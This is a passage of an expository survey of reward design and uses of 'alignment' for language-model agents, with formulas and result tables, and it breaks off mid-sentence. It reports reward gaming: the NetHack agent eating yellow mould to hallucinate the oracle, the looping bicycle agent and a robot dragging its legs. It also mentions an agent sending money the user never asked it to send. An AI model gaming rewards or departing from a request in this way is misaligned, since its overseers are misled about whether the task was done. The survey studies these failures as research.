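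The researchers also tried a prompt with only two example goals and longer instructions. The agent unlocked about as many achievements as before, so its performance didn't depend on the extra examples. But only 34.1% of the suggestions were now good, and 54.8% of the rewarded goals went against common sense. Since an agent can evidently do well on Crafter's achievements while being rewarded mostly for such goals, the number of achievements is weak evidence that the suggested goals are meaningful to people.

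Two later experiments compared the goals of people and models directly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players repeatedly choose one of six potions and try to work out its recipe. Most of the 175 people spread their efforts and gradually learned several recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find one recipe that worked and keep using it, so they succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on a surprise test of all the recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were the most similar to people's, though its runs varied less than people did. Telling models to act as the human participants had little effect. The main comparison used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

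In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 176 people a list of objects in a room and asked them to invent ways to pass the time. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of their ideas, but only 3% of those from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When another person was in the room, 58% of people's ideas involved company, compared with 29% of the model's. Giving the model each participant's values and thinking style changed its shares only slightly, from 3% to 5% and from 29% to 24%. Yet human raters found these ideas more fun and more novel than people's own, which suggests that a goal can appeal to people even if they wouldn't set it themselves.

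A model could fail these tests and still recognise sensible goals for Crafter, because choosing a pastime differs from advising a player in a survival game. But the results are evidence against assuming that a model's choice of goals can substitute for people's. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) found a more basic problem in an agent that had to set its own goals. The agent kept generating the same tasks and was sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

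### From interesting tasks to useful ones

OMNI, which followed ELLM in 2023, separates the two requirements that ELLM's common-sense criterion combines. It estimates learning progress from the agent's recent success rates to identify tasks the agent can learn now. A language model then predicts which of those tasks people would find interesting, and OMNI divides the weight of the others by a thousand.

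Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. Agents learned 14 of the interesting tasks with OMNI, 9 with learning progress alone and 3 with random selection. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting. They classed repetitions such as collecting several pieces of wood as boring, although a player who wants to build a cabin needs to do that. Zhang and colleagues expected any model of interestingness to fail if agents optimised against it hard enough, and proposed correcting it with human feedback.

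Later systems vary both parts of this design. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a model write new tasks and their environments as code, with a second check on whether each task is interesting. *SENSEI* (2025) derives a reward from a vision-language model's comparisons of images and adds a bonus for uncertainty. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), the agent predicts its own learning progress, even on goals it has never tried.

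In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind used one Gemini model to set achievable tasks for a game-playing agent and another to score videos of its attempts. The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in a Viking survival game that was new to it. After several rounds of practice, it passed the scoring model's threshold on all of them. People still shaped what it learned. To help the agent advance through the game, the team told the task-setting model to focus on skills such as crafting and building. They had also adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences between pairs of attempts.

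*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) largely solved the pickaxe problem. Its language model reads a game's source code and writes a small program for each skill, with a test for success and a list of prerequisites. If the agent wants a stone pickaxe but lacks stone or a wooden pickaxe, the program sends it to mine the stone or make the wooden pickaxe first. In a version of Crafter, the median success rate was six times that of earlier methods, and only these agents could reliably make iron tools and mine diamonds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ELLM, which had to use stored suggestions from the original project, while CODE-SHARP used a much more recent model.

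Before CODE-SHARP adds a skill, a language model judges whether its program is correct, feasible for the agent and different from existing skills. A trial then checks that the agent improves at the skill. None of these checks tests whether people want the agent to learn it. Bornemann and colleagues do assess whether the skills match objectives that people find meaningful, but they use achievements that people had already defined for each environment.

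Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, give the importance of a goal its own place in the formula. They rank 256 goals in Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter. Leaving out some rescaling, the priority of practising goal m is:

h(LP(m)) × [w(m) + αD(m)]

LP(m) is the agent's recent learning progress on goal m, and h converts it into a nonnegative number. The weight w(m) is the goal's importance, D(m) measures how much learning m would help with other important goals, and α sets how much that help counts. Before training starts, a language model estimates which goals help with which others, but it doesn't choose w. It also estimates what the agent should be able to do before practicing a goal directly is likely to be worthwhile.

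Suppose the model estimates that making a wooden pickaxe helps with mining stone, with a strength of 0.9, and that collecting a sapling helps equally with growing a plant. For someone who cares only about stone, D is 0.9 for the pickaxe and 0 for the sapling, and these values are swapped for someone who cares only about plants. Only w has changed, much as only the owners' wishes differed in the jigsaw example. Pappalardo and colleagues saw the largest gains when they set w to favour a single target, including progress on some goals where learning progress alone had achieved little or nothing.

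## Why do some papers on language-model agents call a fit with the environment "alignment"?

SayCan and ELLM both put other software around an unmodified language model. Other researchers train the model on the results of its own actions, or use those results to correct its predictions, and some call the outcome "alignment". They are aligning the model's expectations with how an environment works, which was T in the jigsaw example. The principal's wishes affect this process only through the task the researchers set.

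### Functional grounding in GLAM

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the "alignment" between a language model's knowledge and its environment can be wrong. Their remedy is functional grounding. A language model is functionally grounded if its internal processing of words lets it model, predict and control physical or social processes outside it. This takes more than linking the word "key" to pictures of keys. Functional grounding is relative to a particular environment, which may be a simulation with its own physics.

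Their method, GLAM, makes the language model the agent's policy. The agent moves around a simulated room that the software describes in words. It receives an instruction, such as to unlock a door, and has six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". As in SayCan, the software scores each command on a fixed list by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(command | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × …

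It then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and draws a command at random in those proportions. GLAM has no affordance score. Instead, the agent earns a reward for completing the task, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model after each batch of experience. PPO looks for the policy that maximises:

E[ min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ) ]

A is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. The ratio r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Actions with a positive A become more likely and the others less likely, while the clip keeps each update small. For example, if ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive A had a probability of 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 brings no further gain in that update.

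The language model, Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, completed about 80% of its tasks after 250,000 steps of practice and 90% after roughly 600,000. A version without most of its pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was a small conventional agent. On a navigation task, adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" didn't slow Flan-T5 down, presumably because its existing knowledge ruled them out as ways to cross a room. On the same task, the agent trained by trial and error succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for a copy trained to imitate a flawless demonstrator.

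The trained agent handled invented objects fairly well, losing 13% of its success rate. But when Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", it succeeded only 12% of the time. In French, it succeeded 2% of the time on the navigation task, where choosing commands at random succeeds 30% of the time. The rooms worked as before in both tests, so the training had fitted the model to the environment as described in particular English words.

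### The cutting board in TWOSOME

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, name two "misalignment issues". The first is invalid actions. A language model asked for a tomato and lettuce salad may keep trying to add cucumber and pepper, although the kitchen has neither. The second is wrong beliefs about transitions. In their version of the cooking game Overcooked, a cutting board holds only one item, but the model may keep directing the agent to put the lettuce on a board that already has a tomato. Many real cutting boards have room for both, so the model is applying common sense that holds in most kitchens but not in this one.

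The TWOSOME system removes invalid actions by scoring a fixed list of actions, and uses PPO to correct the model's beliefs about transitions. It also corrects a bias toward short commands, which arises because every extra token multiplies a command's score by a number below 1. GLAM largely avoided this bias because its commands were all about the same length. Suppose the model gives each of the four words in "pick up the tomato" a probability of 0.5, and each of the three words in "serve the dish" a probability of 0.45. The products are 0.063 and 0.091, so the agent tries to serve a dish that it hasn't made.

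Word normalisation divides the logarithm of the product by the number of words, which amounts to comparing the average probability per word. The tomato then scores higher, 0.5 to 0.45. Tan and colleagues also tried dividing by the number of tokens, but this overcorrects. The model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op", and "op" is almost certain after "ch", so counting them separately makes the command look better than it should.

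Tan and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to make two salads and do two household tasks. It learned the best policy from 10,000 samples for one salad and 80,000 for the other. PPO without a language model settled on a worse policy, and took more than 500,000 steps to do so on the harder salad. In one household task, the agent had to fetch chips and milk and then turn on the television, for which it needed a free hand. A model trained only to heat a pancake completed this task 97% of the time, while the untrained model hardly ever did. Although the language model needed fewer samples, Tan and colleagues point out that training a small network from scratch takes far less time and computing than fine-tuning a language model.

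### Learned rules in WALL-E

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *WALL-E* that researchers have widely studied alignment with human preferences but have neglected "world alignment" with an environment's dynamics. Their agent plans by searching for the actions with the highest expected sum of rewards, but it applies the reward function to states that a language model predicts. In their sense, the model is misaligned if the predicted states differ from the real ones, whatever the reward function is.

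WALL-E leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and adds rules. In *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts whether each action will succeed, the agent acts, and the software compares the prediction with the result. A language model then infers rules from the agent's experience, such as that making a tool fails unless a table is nearby. It also builds a graph of which materials each product requires and a map of where things are. It turns all this into short computer programs, and the software keeps those that correct the most prediction errors. When the agent proposes its next action, the programs can override the model's prediction and suggest a change of plan.

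Zhou and colleagues tested the agent in Mars, a set of altered versions of Crafter in which, for instance, cows may shoot arrows. Over five rounds of learning, the share of the model's original mistakes that the rules corrected rose from 0% to 92.3%. The average reward in the seven altered worlds rose from 3.6 to 6.7, compared with 5.5 for the best earlier agent based on a language model. Using the language model as a world model without the rules gave a reward of only 3.8. The method performed poorly when several things changed at once, with a reward of 1.3 in the world that had all three kinds of alteration. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent completed 98% of 134 tasks after four rounds.

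Mars changes the world and keeps the scoring the same, while a test of intent tracking does the opposite. An agent could do very well on one test and fail the other.

### Reversing the reward

Carta and colleagues compare GLAM with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for making a language model's answers suit people. In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and PPO usually trains the language model to score well with the reward model. GLAM also uses PPO, but its reward comes from the environment's task instead of people's judgements. T differs too. In RLHF, the next state is the text so far plus the latest token, whereas GLAM's agent has to learn how the room responds. Carta and colleagues see both as cases of one broader approach, and write that they too align language models, "but this time to environments in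 which tasks must be solved".

People still decide what the task is. In GLAM, a programmer decided that reaching the green ball counts as success when the instruction says "go to the green ball". The trained agent follows such instructions better than before, but this improvement depends on the programmer having matched the reward to the words. If the program instead rewarded the agent for reaching any ball except the one named, PPO would train it to disobey.

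The rewards that Tan and colleagues set for Overcooked make the point easy to work through. The last column changes every sign.

| Event | Original reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chopping a correct ingredient | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Delivering the dish that was ordered | +1 | −1 |
| Delivering anything else | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Each step that passes | −0.001 | +0.001 |

For any policy, reversing every reward also reverses every advantage, so PPO's first update pushes each action's probability in the opposite direction. With enough training, the agent should learn to deliver wrong items and never the right one. To do that, it must learn where things are, how to deliver them and which dish to avoid. It wouldn't learn much about cutting boards, because chopping now lowers its reward.

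With a different change to the reward, the agent needs the board again. Suppose a customer orders a plain tomato salad, but the program gives +1 for a tomato and lettuce salad and +0.2 for chopping each of its ingredients. The agent still has to learn that a board holds one item. Its expectations come to match the kitchen as well as they would have with the proper reward. Both "misalignment issues" disappear, but the customer gets lettuce every time.

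WALL-E wouldn't need to learn anything new if its reward were reversed. Replacing F with −F leaves its rules unchanged and changes only which predicted states the planner looks for. For example, the rule that a tool can't be made without a table is equally useful for making the tool and for preventing anyone from making it.

A pretrained model starts with habits, though, so it may take longer to learn a goal when the reward goes against them.

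### An agent that should go left

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) came close to running this test in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, where they use "alignment" to mean a fit with what people want. Their agent plays Bleeding Edge, a team game for consoles. At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three pads that launch them into the main area. The researchers wanted the agent to reliably take one particular pad, a preference a game designer might have.

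They first trained the agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached a pad 56% of the time, most often the middle one. Further training on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89% and spread the agent's choices more evenly. By then it was good at crossing the island, but a designer who preferred one pad would have seen it reach that pad in only about a third of its successful runs.

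The last stage resembles RLHF. A reward model R learned from pairs of runs. It treated the probability that the designer prefers run A to run B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ turns any number into a probability. About 100 comparisons were enough for the model to predict more than 90% of preferences in new pairs. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to get a high reward.

Jelley and colleagues did this once for the left pad and once for the right, changing only the preference and keeping the map, the controls and the starting agent the same. The agent learned to go left consistently, but after about a day of play it succeeded in going right only around 40% of the time. When it started on the right-hand side of the island, it had hardly ever taken the right pad, so it rarely received the reward it needed to learn from. An extra round of imitation, using the 20% of earlier runs that the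 reward model scored highest, solved the problem.

In GLAM's sense, both finished agents are well aligned because they know how to cross the island. In Jelley and colleagues' sense, each is aligned with one designer and would be misaligned with the other. However, the designers were hypothetical, and a program ranked the runs by a fixed rule. The experiment is therefore evidence that an agent can be trained towards a stated preference, but it didn't test how well the method works when a person's wishes are vague or inconsistent.

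### The case for the word

In ordinary English, things are aligned if they agree or line up, whether or not anyone's wishes are involved. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, start from this meaning. They treat alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what is being aligned and with what. In the work on GLAM, TWOSOME and WALL-E, a language model, or its predictions, should agree with the dynamics of a stated environment. Carta and colleagues define functional grounding, Tan and colleagues list the failures they have in mind, and Zhou and colleagues state that they don't mean human preferences. The paper that introduced ALFWorld in 2020 already had a title about aligning text and embodied environments.

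There is also a practical argument for this usage, because an agent that is trying its best to fill the customer's order still fails if it keeps putting two vegetables on one board. Jha and colleagues identify a common concept of alignment, "task reliability", under which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. By that standard the cutting board error counts as misalignment, since it leaves the customer without a salad. But task reliability is judged against the developers' intentions, so an agent that reliably makes the wrong salad fails at it even though the agent fits its environment.

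But the phrase "AI alignment" already had another use. Jha and colleagues trace it to work around 2016 on preventing very capable future systems from pursuing harmful goals, and say that other researchers picked it up later. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, add that in public debate "alignment" suggests moral harmony with human values, even where the technical meaning is much narrower. The papers that use the word for a fit with the environment do define it, but this doesn't settle whether their usage misleads anyone about progress.

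### The usage in 2025 and 2026

*Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (2025) gives the most exact definition of the environmental sense. It defines "agent-environment misalignment" as a mismatch between the state transition an agent expects and the one that occurs, caused by an interface that conveys too little information. An agent might be told that its action failed but not why.

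Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) also use the word this way in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, though the title doesn't mention the environment. They describe a "misalignment between semantic planning and environmental reality", as when an agent plans to slice something without holding a knife. Their system, WorldMind, has the agent predict the result of each action and write down a rule when the prediction is wrong, for example that it has to walk to a container before putting anything in it. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, success rose from 41.6% to 50.8% in one household simulator and from 41.2% to 49.2% in another.

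WorldMind also stores what Ren and colleagues call "Goal Experience", which consists of general procedures drawn from attempts that the simulator's script marked as successful. Despite the name, it contains no information about what a particular person wants.

*GLOVE* (2026) applies the word "alignment" to an agent's memory, which is misaligned if the outcomes it implies no longer match how the environment responds. This can happen because an action now has a different result, or because the same apparent result now has a different consequence for the task. The second case is close to a change in R, so the environmental sense of alignment doesn't always concern only T.

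In the same year, *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) used "misalignment" for an action that departs from what the user asked. In one example, a user tells an agent to request $30, and the agent proposes to call the function that sends money. The agent may correctly predict that the money will leave the account, so its expectations can match the environment even though its action is not what the user asked for. The Overcooked agent has the reverse problem when it is trying to make the right salad but is mistaken about the board.

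Other papers use different terms for much the same gap between a model's knowledge and an environment. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) calls the missing ability "world modeling" and trains it by reducing the difference between predicted and actual next states. *EnvRL* (2026) uses the term "environment dynamics". Alongside the usual training for reward, it trains the model to predict the next state and to work out which action led from one state to another, and it gives these two tasks less weight over time. This keeps the training that teaches T distinct from the training that pursues R.

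"Grounding" is the obvious replacement for "alignment" here, but its meaning has broadened too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) combines the two words in "Grounded Alignment" and argues that current methods train models to sound aligned without being grounded. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies "grounding" separately to goals, states, actions and rewards, so an agent might be well grounded in what it can do but badly grounded in what somebody wants done.

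## Whose wishes does a reward supplied by a language model express?

In GLAM and TWOSOME, a programmer wrote the reward and a language model learned to maximize it. In other systems, the language model supplies some of the reward. In ELLM, for example, it does so by suggesting goals. Whether such a reward expresses anyone's wishes depends on whether the designers use it to help an agent learn a task that somebody else has defined, or to define the task.

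A reward meant only to help can accidentally define the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small extra reward for making progress, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on every lap.

### Rewards that only speed up learning

Reward shaping means adding a reward to make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of it that can't produce the bicycle problem. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which says how promising that state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's own reward plus:

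F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose for now that we leave out γ, which makes later rewards count for less, and that the cyclist's potential rises by 1 with every metre nearer the goal. Riding ten metres closer then adds 10 to the reward and riding back subtracts 10, so a lap adds nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent was rewarded for riding closer but not penalised for riding away.

The proof takes a few lines. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to:

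[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the expected total of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. In a task that ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, so the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero.

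Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, summarised in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), that no other added reward preserves the best policies under all transition dynamics. For any other bonus, there is some environment in which the agent earns more reward by abandoning the task.

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which an agent may never reach. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping learns exactly like one without shaping that starts with different estimates of how good its actions are. The potential works like a first guess that experience later corrects, so if training stops early, the guess may still affect the agent's behaviour. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

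### Background knowledge as a potential

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, use potential-based shaping to give an agent a language model's knowledge about the environment. They first let a novelty-seeking agent explore without a task and record what it does. They then give the language model captions of short stretches of this record, but no information about the later task, and turn its responses into a potential for shaping.

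They tried three ways of doing this. In one, the model writes computer code that calculates Φ. In another, it picks the better of two five-step stretches, and a neural network learns a potential that accounts for the model's choices. In the third, the model suggests goals, and a state has a high potential if it closely matches a goal the model suggested in similar circumstances. Some of these potentials depend on the agent's recent history as well as its present state, but the terms still cancel because each moment's potential is added once and subtracted once.

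The agents had to find objects in a large grid world. The recorded exploration came from tasks whose targets were never keys or purple objects, yet the potentials still sped up learning for those targets. They also helped with new kinds of tasks, such as visiting two objects in order, which the comparison methods could hardly learn. In Crafter, agents using the preference and goal versions were much faster to learn to make a wooden pickaxe, the step that ELLM's language model never suggested.

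Zhang and colleagues give avoiding walls and grabbing food as examples of background knowledge. Walls block every player, but seeking food, like avoiding lava, suits only a player who wants to survive. If a tester wrote a task reward for starving, a potential that favours food would slow the agent down at first, but the best policy would still be to starve. A wrong guess about what the tester wants therefore lengthens training but does not change the goal.

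### A wish in the prompt

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, use a language model's judgement as the whole reward. Before training, a user describes how they want the agent to behave or gives examples. After each episode, the software sends GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's text, an account of what happened and a question about whether the agent did as the user wanted. The agent receives a reward of 1 if GPT-3 answers yes and 0 otherwise.

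"Reward Design with Language Models" used the Ultimatum Game as one of its tests. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers they think unfair, and they differ in how low an offer they will accept. The agent had to play for simulated users, one of whom rejected anything below 30% of the money and another anything below 60%. GPT-3, which supplied the rewards, saw only examples of what each user liked, and a single example was enough if it came with a short explanation. Without the explanation, the accuracy of its rewards fell by about 32 percentage points.

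In the second test, two players each chose a move in a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the user named a principle for judging the outcome, such as equal payoffs or the highest total. In the third, an agent called Alice bargained with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. GPT-3 was given three annotated examples showing whether the user wanted Alice to be stubborn, competitive, versatile or a push-over.

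| Task | Correct rewards, comparison | Correct rewards, GPT-3 with the wish | Agent's accuracy, comparison | Agent's accuracy, GPT-3 with the wish | Agent's accuracy, exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Bargaining | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the first and third rows, the baseline is a small model trained on the same examples. In the second row, it is GPT-3 without the user's principle, which shows what the stated wish adds to the model's default. The bargaining agents also behaved very differently. On average, the push-over finished about 3 points behind Bob, and the competitive agent finished about 3 points ahead.

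The researchers had defined all these wishes with exact rules so that they could mark the answers. In a pilot study, they asked ten people to choose a bargaining style of their own, such as "polite" or "ambitious", and to label and explain three sample negotiations. They trained one agent on each person's labels and another on the same labels with every yes and no swapped. People then rated how well each agent fit their style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56.

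This is direct evidence that such a reward can follow what a real person asked for. However, the study was small and the comparison was easy, since the other agent had learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Three examples can't cover every case, so GPT-3 had to rely on the usual meaning of "polite" for the rest. An agent trained for another polite person might also have scored 3.72.

### Judging events in a dungeon

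*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) bases an agent's reward on a language model's judgments of events in a game. The game is NetHack, in which a player explores a dungeon that is different every time. It prints short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared 500,000 pairs of these messages and picked from each pair the one that suggested better play, or neither. A reward model learned to predict these choices, using the same formula as the reward model for Bleeding Edge. To stop the agent from repeating itself, the software divides the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times that message has appeared in the episode, so opening a second door is worth an eighth as much as opening the first.

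The standard prompt expressed the researchers' own wishes. It instructed Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Another version left this instruction out, so the model had to infer what counts as good play. Agents trained with that version scored lower but still did well, so Llama 2 evidently had knowledge of what NetHack players usually try to do.

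An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Motif helps because it rewards steps that lead to later success. For example, the agent is rewarded immediately for opening a door, whereas points may come much later. In tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward alone or with a novelty bonus never succeeded, while agents trained with Motif's reward made substantial progress. Larger versions of Llama 2 also gave better results, as one would expect if the benefit comes from knowledge of the game.

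Motif's reward partly reflects typical preferences. A NetHack player starts with a pet and gets points for killing it. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time, and the agent trained on Motif's reward did so 33.4% of the time, with large differences between runs. Most players would presumably prefer the second agent's behaviour.

The researchers could also steer the agent by putting a different wish in the prompt. Compared with the prompt that gave no hint, asking for gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, asking for combat led to 150% more kills, and asking it to go down led to 17% more descents. But the combat prompt also made Llama 2 rank attacking the player's own dog higher, although it had ranked harming pets near the bottom under the standard prompt. The combat prompt mentioned killing monsters "for instance" and didn't mention pets. A player who asks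 for more fighting may still want the dog left alone, so the agent could follow the wording of the request more closely while departing further from what the player wants.

### The oracle and the yellow mould

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Earlier methods had made no progress on it without human demonstrations. With the task's reward and Motif's together, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, even though it almost never left the first level.

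The agent had learned to wait, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mould. It killed the mould and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. Monsters then looked like other characters. The agent stayed near one without attacking it until it happened to look like the oracle, and the software recorded a success.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. Each reward leads to acceptable behaviour when the agent trains on it alone, but their sum leads to behaviour nobody wanted. The agent trained only on the task's reward never discovered the trick. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon as intended.

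Although the name attributes the problem to the combination, the task's reward was wrong from the start because it accepted anything that looked like the oracle. Other agents didn't exploit this mistake, and Motif's reward taught its agent the survival skills needed to do so. When the researchers changed the check so that hallucinating agents couldn't pass, Motif's agent still found the real oracle, though less often. Potential-based shaping wouldn't have fixed the problem, because it preserves the best policy for the task's reward, even if that policy is to eat the mould.

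### Reward functions written as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the reward function. GPT-4 receives the code of a robot simulator and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate rewards. The software trains an agent on each one and measures the result with a fitness function, F. GPT-4 then revises the best candidate, and the cycle runs five times. The final rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. *Text2Touch* (2025) found a similar advantage for a robot hand that manipulates objects by touch, and its rewards used about a tenth as many variables as the human-written reward.

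In Eureka, the task description and above all F, which the makers of the tasks wrote, express the human's aim. GPT-4 can propose any reward, but Eureka keeps a candidate only if the agent trained on it does well on F. Some of the winning rewards even conflicted with the experts' own. GPT-4 therefore mainly contributes knowledge of what helps a robot succeed.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want. In one test, they had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Although the new gait was slower, most of the 20 people asked preferred it to the one Eureka had found using F.

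| Method | From the principal | From typical preferences | From world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The task reward | Parts of the potential, such as seeking food | Other parts, such as avoiding walls |
| Kwon and colleagues | The description or examples in the prompt | What a word like "polite" usually means | Judging what happened in the episode |
| Motif | Any wish in the prompt, and any task reward | Sparing the pet | Which events lead to progress |
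| Eureka | The task description, F and any comments | Assumptions about good movement that nobody specified | Which measurable quantities help the robot succeed |

In most of these experiments, "the principal" was a researcher or a benchmark's designer. The exceptions are Kwon and colleagues' pilot study and, to some extent, the comments on the humanoid's gait.

### Comparing the rewards with human judgement

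More recent work has tested such rewards on wishes that are harder to measure than a score. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) describes a four-legged robot that should trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones. It still earns a high reward because it moves forward. A robot trained with Eureka to canter scored 0.8% on a measure of whether its footfalls matched that gait. The paper's own system, in which a model watches videos of the robot and the software keeps a record of earlier attempts, scored 70.5%.

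People who compared the results for three unusual gaits preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of cases, a modest advantage. The models that rated the final videos could be badly wrong. They gave one method's trot 3.94 out of 5, although that trot scored 0% on a measure that included leg coordination.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm with rewards from a person and from two models. The table shows how often the arm succeeded after training, in 20 trials per task.

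| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Google has since replaced the Gemini model, so the gap may now be smaller. RoboReward's training data included the same video paired with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns full marks if that was the request, but only partial marks if the request was to put the pepper on a shelf. This teaches the reward model to make the reward depend on the request even when the scene is the same, but it doesn't teach the model about wishes that the request leaves out.

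A model's judgements can also reflect preferences that did not come from any principal or rater. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed systematically in their values, even when the researchers controlled the source and amount of preference data. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics, and that prompting them to reflect a particular group wasn't enough to fix this. Steering a reward towards a bargaining style seems easier.

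A language model can imitate the people whose responses determine the reward, instead of judging an agent's behaviour. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) tested this with data from studies of health-related behaviour change. The best models estimated rewards about as accurately as human guessers. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was more accurate than assuming that everyone responds in the average way, but less accurate than estimating from a sample of real behaviour.

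Rewards are even harder to get right for answers tailored to one person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Stronger language models did about as well. Trained raters agreed only moderately with one another, so no single reward could have matched them all.

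Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, gave reward models pairs of answers, one that met a particular user's requirements and one that ignored them. Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the suitable answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The researchers attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between personal requirements and what people generally like. But human raters had also scored the unsuitable answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so the models may have made some of their correct choices because the suitable answers were better in general.

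## Can knowledge of what people usually want stand in for what one person wants?

Knowledge of typical preferences resembles both world knowledge and knowledge of intent. It concerns what people want, but it holds whoever is asking, and a language model can learn from text that most people keep milk in the fridge. It helps a reward model predict what an unknown user would choose, but only to the extent that the user's preferences match other people's. Researchers have measured how much people agree about tidying.

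### Asking people where things go

In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) designed the tidying task that ELLM's robot later attempted, and set it in existing simulated homes. The robot is not told which objects to move. To decide where objects belong, Kant and colleagues paid 372 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs. Each worker saw an object and a type of room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the surfaces in the room into three groups: where the object belongs in a tidy house, where it might turn up before anyone has tidied, and where it is unlikely to be in either case. Ten workers judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room. A surface counts as a correct place for an object if more than half of the ten said the object belongs there.

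Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

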